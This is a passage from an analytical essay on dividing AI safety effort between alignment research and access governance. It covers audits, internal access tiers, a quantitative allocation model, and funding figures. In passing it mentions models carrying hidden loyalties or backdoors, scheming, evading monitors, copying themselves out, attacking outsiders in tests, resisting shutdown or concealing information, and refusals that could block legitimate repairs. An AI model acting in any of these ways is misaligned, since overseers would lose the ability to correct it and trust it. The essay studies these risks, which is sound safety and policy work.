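Outside reviewers are one response. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a White House document in September 2026 that pledged cooperation with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Reviewers could look for signs of both risks at once, for instance by checking whether anyone had secretly trained a model to favour its owner. Ngo's comparison of backdoors with hidden aims applies here, because a secret loyalty might appear only when a particular person gives an order.

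The companies still have a lot of control over these reviews. Anthropic plans to give "embedded" evaluators access comparable to an employee's, but the first evaluator it named, Accenture, has had a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that those embedded at a company shouldn't have significant commercial ties to it.

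Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, from unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish. Anthropic does reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. The details that reveal a risk may also be trade secrets, which makes redaction hard to rule out, but a company that can remove damaging findings is in effect reviewing itself.

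Reviewers also lack reliable methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside test settings. Better tests of the goals models pursue would make outside audits more useful, and developing those tests is alignment research.

A second response is to limit access inside the company. Stix and colleagues propose tiers of access based on necessity and perhaps security clearance, with one body to oversee decisions about internal use and another to enforce the rules. They also want developers to test models for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, before using them internally. Tiers would make it harder for a single employee to misuse a model. They are less useful against the executives who appoint the overseers, unless someone outside the executives' control has a say.

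Developers could also train models to refuse illegitimate orders, even from the people in charge. If a chief executive told an AI agent to alter the next model's training data so that the new model would secretly side with him against the board, an agent with the right training would refuse. Such training is motivational alignment, because it shapes what the model is willing to do, but its purpose here is to prevent misuse.

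Such training works only while people can't undo it. *Alignment is not all you need* suggests that alignment could help against misuse if the most capable models have safeguards nobody can remove. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* calls the guardrails on open-weight models trivial to remove. A developer's own staff can retrain a model or switch to a helpful-only version, so the company has to control who may do either. Refusals therefore depend on access control. But when the person who sets the access rules is the one misusing the model, access control isn't enough without refusals or some outside authority.

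Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that an AI system people can correct is also one they can redirect towards harmful ends. But a model that resists bad orders, or a usurper's attempt to retrain it, may also resist good orders and legitimate repairs. A model that simply stops helping mostly avoids this problem, and needs no lasting aim to do so. Active resistance, such as alerting outsiders, is riskier because the model may have misunderstood the situation. OpenAI and Anthropic included whistleblowing among the problems they looked for in their 2025 tests.

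The table compares these measures with those in earlier sections. "The other risk" means misalignment for measures that restrict people and misuse for measures that shape or study a model's aims. Monitoring and outside audits address both risks, so their last entries cover either one.

| Measure | Helps if planning is separable | Helps if it is not | Can make the other risk worse |
|---|---|---|---|
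| Customer checks | Yes, by keeping some malicious people from a planner that would serve them | Little, since vetted customers get a model with the same aims | Somewhat, if developers respond by keeping their best models for internal use |
| Weight security | Yes, against thieves | Yes, since some defences also stop a model from copying itself out | Somewhat, if secrecy keeps outside researchers from studying the model |
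| Limits on open release | Yes, until someone publishes a comparable model | Somewhat, by keeping models from reckless developers | Yes, by hindering independent safety research and encouraging internal races |
| Internal access limits | Yes, against ordinary staff but less against executives | Yes, if they also limit what AI agents can reach | Somewhat, if they exclude staff who would notice a problem |
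| Monitoring of users and agents | Yes | Yes, unless the model can evade it | Little |
| Training models to refuse harmful or illegitimate orders | Yes, while nobody can remove the training | Somewhat, if the refusals extend to harm nobody ordered | Little for misuse, though strong resistance could hinder repairs |
| Training models to follow users' intentions | Yes, by reducing harm from badly worded goals | Yes, if the training changes the model's aims as well as its manners | Yes, by making models more useful to malicious users and designers |
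| Research on detecting and changing a model's aims | Somewhat, by checking that the planner has none and finding planted loyalties | Yes | Yes, if malicious designers use the methods to install their own aims |
| Outside audits | Yes, especially against misuse by the developer | Yes, as far as tests can reveal a model's aims | Little, apart from the risk of leaks |

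## How to divide effort when separability is uncertain

Developers, funders and governments have to divide their effort before anyone knows whether strong planning will stay separate from outcome-seeking motivation. They can still work out which division would do best on average, given how likely they think separability is, and how much they would lose if they were wrong. A small model helps with both questions. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured, and serve only to show what affects the answer.

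### A model with two risks

Let *x* be the share of safety effort that goes to motivational alignment, so that 1 − *x* goes to access governance. *A* is the expected loss from misalignment if nobody works on it, and *U* is the same for misuse. (A loss of 0.10 could stand for a 10% chance of catastrophe.) The total expected loss is

*A* · exp(−*ax*) + *U* · exp(−*u*(1 − *x*))

where *a* and *u* say how quickly each kind of work reduces its own risk. With *a* = 2, the first tenth of all effort removes about 18% of the misalignment loss if it goes to alignment, and the next tenth removes 18% of what is left. The economist Charles Jones uses a similar curve in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025).

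Returns also diminish in ordinary computer security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result that, under broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it, because the last weaknesses cost the most to remove.

At the best division, moving a little effort either way gains nothing. That gives

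*x* = [*u* + ln(*aA* / (*uU*))] / (*a* + *u*)

kept between 0 and 1.

Separability affects the answer through *A* and *U*. Let *s* be the probability that separability holds and lasts, including after firms turn planners into agents. Suppose the misalignment loss is 0.02 if planning is separable, since badly specified goals still do damage, and 0.10 if it isn't. Suppose the misuse loss is 0.08 if planning is separable and 0.05 if it isn't, since a system with its own aims makes a less dependable accomplice. *A* and *U* are the averages of these figures, weighted by *s*. With *a* and *u* both set to 2, the results are:

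| Probability of separability (*s*) | Misalignment loss (*A*) | Misuse loss (*U*) | Alignment's best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.084 | 0.056 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 0.028 | 0.077 | 25% |

Confidence in separability therefore matters a good deal, but alignment's best share is still 15% even at *s* = 1. The evidence from tests and incidents doesn't determine *s*, though 0.9 is hard to defend because agents have attacked outsiders during their own developers' tests.

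More effective access measures can warrant a smaller share of the effort. If their effectiveness, *u*, rises from 2 to 4 at *s* = 0.9, alignment's best share rises from 25% to 38%, because a small amount of access work then removes most of the misuse.

Jones's curve also includes some risk that no amount of spending can remove. Some misuse risk may well be of this kind, because customer checks can't reach people who run open-weight models. If access work could remove only half of the misuse loss, alignment's best share at *s* = 0.9 would be 42%.

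### Work that reduces both risks

Some alignment work also reduces misuse, for instance by making a model's refusals harder to get around. The calculation so far leaves this out, but we can include it by multiplying the misuse term by exp(−*cx*). With *c* = 1, alignment work reduces misuse half as fast as access work does, and the best share of effort for alignment at *s* = 0.9 rises from 25% to 56%.

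That is a change of 31 percentage points, almost as large as the 35-point change from lowering *s* from 0.9 to 0.2 in the first version. So someone who is nearly sure that planning is separable, but thinks alignment work has this side benefit, should divide effort in about the same way as someone who doubts separability and sees no such benefit.

Access work can also reduce misalignment risk, since weight security can stop a model from copying itself out. The next table gives the best share of effort for alignment when access work reduces misalignment risk at the same rate, and when both effects operate.

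| Side benefit | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% | 25% |
| Alignment work also reduces misuse | 100% | 87% | 56% |
| Access work also reduces misalignment | 24% | 8% | 0% |
| Both | 70% | 46% | 0% |

The zeros are the model's best support for the strong recommendation that alignment should wait. They occur only if access work as a whole reduces misalignment half as fast as alignment work does. That rate may be reasonable for isolated networks and limits on outgoing data, but it is far too high for passport checks.

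A side effect can also be harmful. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques probably make misuse easier, which would make *c* negative. With *c* = −1, alignment's best share at *s* = 0.9 falls to 12%. An overall figure for "alignment" combines training that makes refusals hard to remove with training that makes a model more obedient, although the two push *c* in opposite directions. A funder could therefore learn more about where to spend its money by estimating the side effects of particular projects than by refining its estimate of *s*.

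### The price of a wrong bet

An average can hide a very bad outcome. The table below compares three divisions, without side benefits, once the truth about separability is known.

| Share for alignment | Loss if planning is separable | Loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (best if separable) | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 50% | 0.037 | 0.055 |
| 67% (best if not separable) | 0.047 | 0.052 |

Betting on separability and being wrong adds 0.031 to the lowest achievable loss, while betting against it and being wrong adds 0.017. An even split adds less than 0.008 whether or not separability holds, so with these numbers it protects against both mistakes at little added loss. The first mistake is worse because misalignment is assigned the largest single loss, 0.10. A reader who thinks engineered pandemics are the greater danger could choose figures that make the second mistake worse.

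The model leaves out several things that matter:

- **Timing.** It treats all effort as simultaneous, though some work takes years to pay off.
- **Adaptation.** Criminals who can't pass one company's checks may go to another company.
- **Other developers.** The value of keeping one model closed depends on when somebody else publishes a similar one.
- **The total.** It divides a fixed amount of effort, and more of one kind of work always means less of the other.

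The last of these may be the most serious. Jones asks how much a society should spend to counter the combined threat from malicious users and a superintelligent system that acts by itself. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year is justified, even with no weight on future generations. The average across his simulations exceeds 8%. Stanford GSB (2026) puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

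Jones's results also depend on guesses. In his baseline, he assumes that the risk of extinction is 1% over about a decade, that half of this risk is removable, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He finds that spending nothing can be right when the risk is low and the spending is ineffective. But if he is even roughly right about the scale of spending, increasing funding for both kinds of safety work is more useful than arguing over which should lose money to the other.

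### The case that a shift is premature

Critics can accept much of this and still object to shifting effort away from alignment now. Their first reason is that alignment research takes years, so it has to start early.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quantifies the value of starting safety research early. In the model, a developer's AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research, and customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later risk, so knowledge gained earlier protects more of the period.

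In Gan's main scenario, the chance of losing control of the AI is 75% if the developer keeps only 5% of its computing power for safety. Raising that share to a steady 15%, which reduces service to customers, lowers the chance to 58%. If the developer instead puts about 26% into safety during the first three-tenths of the capability gains and 5% after that, the chance falls to 52% with the same loss of service. A more finely timed schedule lowers the chance to 51%.

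Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes his results as a conditional scenario, not an estimate. When he starts from 25% instead, front-loading brings the chance down to 14%. He also assumes that safety knowledge doesn't go out of date, which favours early work, though some of what researchers learned from GPT-3 probably has. He relaxes that assumption in other tests. The direction of the result seems reasonable, but his model treats the danger as misalignment, so it can't compare alignment work with access work.

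Second, a wrong bet may be hard to undo. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of organisations and their staff, estimates that the number of people in technical AI safety has grown by about 21% a year. If half of them left, the field would need more than three and a half years at that rate to recover its numbers, and longer to recover its experience. A developer that found an unrequested aim in its newest model probably couldn't wait that long.

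The third reason is that talk of misuse may make misalignment seem like a distraction, because policymakers already understand criminals and spies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes an argument that has this effect. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity's existence only where human frailty plays a part, so reducing the relevant frailties reduces the threat. People have good reasons to reduce them anyway, so there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over.

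The last step, which the paper calls open to debate, doesn't follow. Suppose an agent can do serious damage only if a tired engineer approves its request without reading it. The engineer's tiredness is then necessary for the damage, but it may be much easier to build an agent that doesn't send such requests than to keep engineers from getting tired.

The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces the field through a database of 323 events, interprets the change as part of a wider turn from safety to security. But the name is weak evidence about priorities, since AISI also leads an international coalition that funds alignment research with grants of up to £1 million (AISI, *The Alignment Project*).

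The newsletter writer thezvi makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, saying that the prospectus for its share sale mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter and plays down the danger. But roughly 80 of the 261 main pages in an earlier draft reviewed by Reuters concerned risk factors, and the draft warned that models might resist shutdown or conceal information, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A prospectus is meant to attract investors and protect the company from lawsuits, so its tone and length aren't good measures of what Anthropic's researchers work on.

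### What supporters of a shift can answer

Supporters can reply that access measures work now. A developer can require identity documents within months, whereas an alignment project may produce nothing usable before the next model arrives. People are also already misusing models, so each month of delay in access work lets some of that misuse continue. This is a good argument for customer checks, but it doesn't apply to every access measure. The strongest weight security takes years to build, so it needs an early start as much as alignment research does.

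Advocates of access governance can also argue that access failures are just as permanent as alignment failures, because nobody can recall stolen or published weights. If irreversibility is a reason to keep funding alignment, it is also a reason to protect weights.

A stolen copy is permanent, as supporters say, but the damage from it may not be if defenders can adapt in time. If planning isn't separable, a stolen model may also have aims that neither the developer nor the thief intended, so theft spreads the risk of misalignment as well as misuse. Irreversibility is therefore a reason not to postpone either alignment or access work. This defeats the strong recommendation but not the weak one, which asks only for more access work.

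Their third reply is that neglect should count. The first million dollars spent on a problem usually does more good than the hundredth, so the next million can do more good on a smaller danger that nobody works on. In the model, alignment's best share of effort is 25% when the person spending it is 90% sure that planning is separable (*s* = 0.9). If 70% of effort already goes to alignment, the next small amount prevents about six times as much loss in access work as in alignment. But if only 10% goes to alignment, the next small amount prevents nearly twice as much loss in alignment as in access work.

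Neglect can therefore favour either side, depending on where effort goes now. yieldthought claimed in 2022 that investment was "dramatically weighted towards alignment". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls the shortfall in safety and alignment research "colossal" and puts spending on this research close to zero as a share of GDP. In its model, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid existential risk, even if each of two bad outcomes has only a 1% chance, which is near the bottom of experts' estimates. The claims about weighting and shortfall could both be true, since alignment might receive most of a tiny total.

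Some recent writers reject the choice between alignment and access governance. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that robustness, technical control of AI systems and "especially good governance" seem essential to preventing catastrophic misuse, but they still argue that misalignment is dangerous. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists cyber attacks alongside loss of control and warns that automated AI research could amplify both.

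### Where the effort goes now

The available figures on people and money aren't broken down by alignment and access governance, so they are only a rough guide to how neglected each is. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts full-time equivalents in technical and non-technical work.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | about 300 | about 600 |
| Non-technical work (policy, governance, advocacy) | about 100 | about 500 |
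| Technical share | 75% | 55% |

The "technical" and "non-technical" categories don't match alignment and access governance, so this doesn't show that yieldthought's claim was right for 2022 or that much of the shift has happened since. Governance researchers also work on liability, treaties and disclosure. About 100 of the technical people work at METR, Apollo Research and AISI, which mainly test models, and such tests serve both alignment and access governance.

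The author's more detailed labels help a little more. Adding up the entries gives about 120 people at organisations listed under interpretability, which is mostly alignment work, and 21 at the five listed under AI security. This gap may overstate how neglected security is, because the list covers only organisations in the AI safety field. It leaves out the ordinary security engineers who protect developers' servers and the staff of companies that check passports, who together may far outnumber alignment researchers.

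The counts are rough. The author estimated them from team pages, LinkedIn and published research, and assigned each organisation's current size to every year since it was founded. One commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the present total might be too low by 50 to 100%. Another thought AI capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year, faster than safety research.

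Grants are split more evenly between technical safety and governance than yieldthought described. *A genealogy of AI safety* shows governance funding rising from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. Governments have since become major funders. The database lists $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British research agency. One person compiled the database, and it covers recent years in more detail than early ones.

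Developers publish very little about their spending. Anthropic disclosed that safety received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026, and 12% of the part that AI systems drove. The 6% covers all safety work, so it doesn't show how much went to alignment. The Indian Express reports that the draft prospectus gave no figure for safety spending.

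Even so, it suggests that developers matter more than donors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, that would be roughly $350 million in six months. The itemised grants in *A genealogy of AI safety* total about $335 million over the two and a half years from 2024 to mid-2026. The 6% comes from a single week, and some internal use isn't research, but even half the developer's figure would be very large compared with the grants.

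### How far people and money can move

Computing power is easy to reassign. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared resource and can move them from customers to research, though it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured to aligning superintelligent AI over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Money can also be moved quickly and lost quickly. The FTX Future Fund, which offered the prize yieldthought wrote for, gave named AI safety projects $18.7 million in about six months of 2022. Then its backer collapsed, and some recipients had to return money.

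Many people are hard to move between alignment and access governance because the work requires different skills. An interpretability researcher would need years of retraining to take over the design of a chip's security features, and a compliance officer who reviews passports can't study a model's internal activity. But someone who tests whether a model will attack a network can work on misuse one month and misalignment the next, since the skills are nearly the same.

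Organisations have shifted effort, mostly from technical research towards policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, switched from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. The research group FAR.AI set up a technical governance division after raising more than $30 million, as *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes. It expanded its other programmes at the same time, so it added access-related work without taking staff from alignment. This approach avoids the harm of moving staff to the wrong area, but it depends on new funding.

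### Three kinds of decision-maker

The model has a single decision-maker who can move any effort anywhere. In practice, laboratories, funders and governments control different resources, and the next unit of effort takes a different form for each.

A developer's alignment work mostly uses chips and researchers. Customer checks use few chips, and their main costs are compliance staff and lost sales. A company that cut its alignment research would therefore free computing power that its customer checks couldn't use, and would probably put it into the next model. Anthropic's draft prospectus said that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and researchers, and that the company needs frequent releases to stay competitive.

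A laboratory, then, must often choose between safety and something it can sell. Gan asks whether computing power for more safety research should come from customers or from capability research. Taking chips from customers reduces their services immediately, whereas taking chips from capability research delays better models. In his main case, taking them from capability research sacrifices less once that research uses more than about 64% of computing power. Anthropic's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of computing spending went to something other than serving paying customers. Applied to those accounts, Gan's model implies that taking extra computing power for safety from capability research would sacrifice less than taking it from customers.

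Commercial incentives differ between access governance and alignment. Stolen weights would help a competitor, so a developer has a selfish reason to protect them, though the public has a stronger reason to want them protected. Better methods for detecting a model's aims benefit every developer, including those that paid nothing. Anthropic said the returns on its safety investments were unclear, but that it expected the market to reward trustworthy and secure systems, according to Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. Customers can notice a leak of their data more easily than a model's hidden aim, so the market may reward security first.

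A laboratory can also reduce risk by waiting. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns. A delay can give both alignment and access governance time to catch up, but it reduces sales. thezvi notes that Anthropic won't slow development unless the rest of the industry does too.

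**Funders.** A foundation can pay independent researchers, for whom a few hundred thousand dollars makes a visible difference, but it can't install identity checks at OpenAI or decide who enters Anthropic's buildings. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian alignment projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year under the British-led programme. The same sum would do almost nothing for an isolated data centre. A funder might sensibly favour alignment even if it thinks separability quite likely, because its money can buy more alignment work. It can also support research on access, such as independent tests of companies' identity checks.

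Funders also have to consider what other funders support. If the UK government stops paying for a kind of research, the next private grant for that research becomes more valuable. The Alignment Project's applications are closed, and AISI says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

**Governments.** Only a government can bind every developer in a country, including those that would prefer to do nothing. Anthropic itself argues that laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices are no longer enough and that governments must play a larger role. Governments mainly lack political attention and technical staff, so a bill on customer checks may crowd out one on testing models' aims even when there is money for both.

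Some rules are also easier to enforce than others. An inspector can verify whether a company checks its customers or keeps its weights on an isolated network. A minimum budget for alignment is much harder to police. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Regulators can detect large amounts of computing power, and cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. But as Gan points out, safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research, and genuine safety work can make models more capable. A company could meet the quota by relabelling capability projects as safety research.

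This gives governments a reason to use their legal powers mostly for access rules, and to support alignment through grants and independent tests. The reason depends on what an inspector can check rather than on a planner's goals, so it applies even if governments think separability is unlikely.
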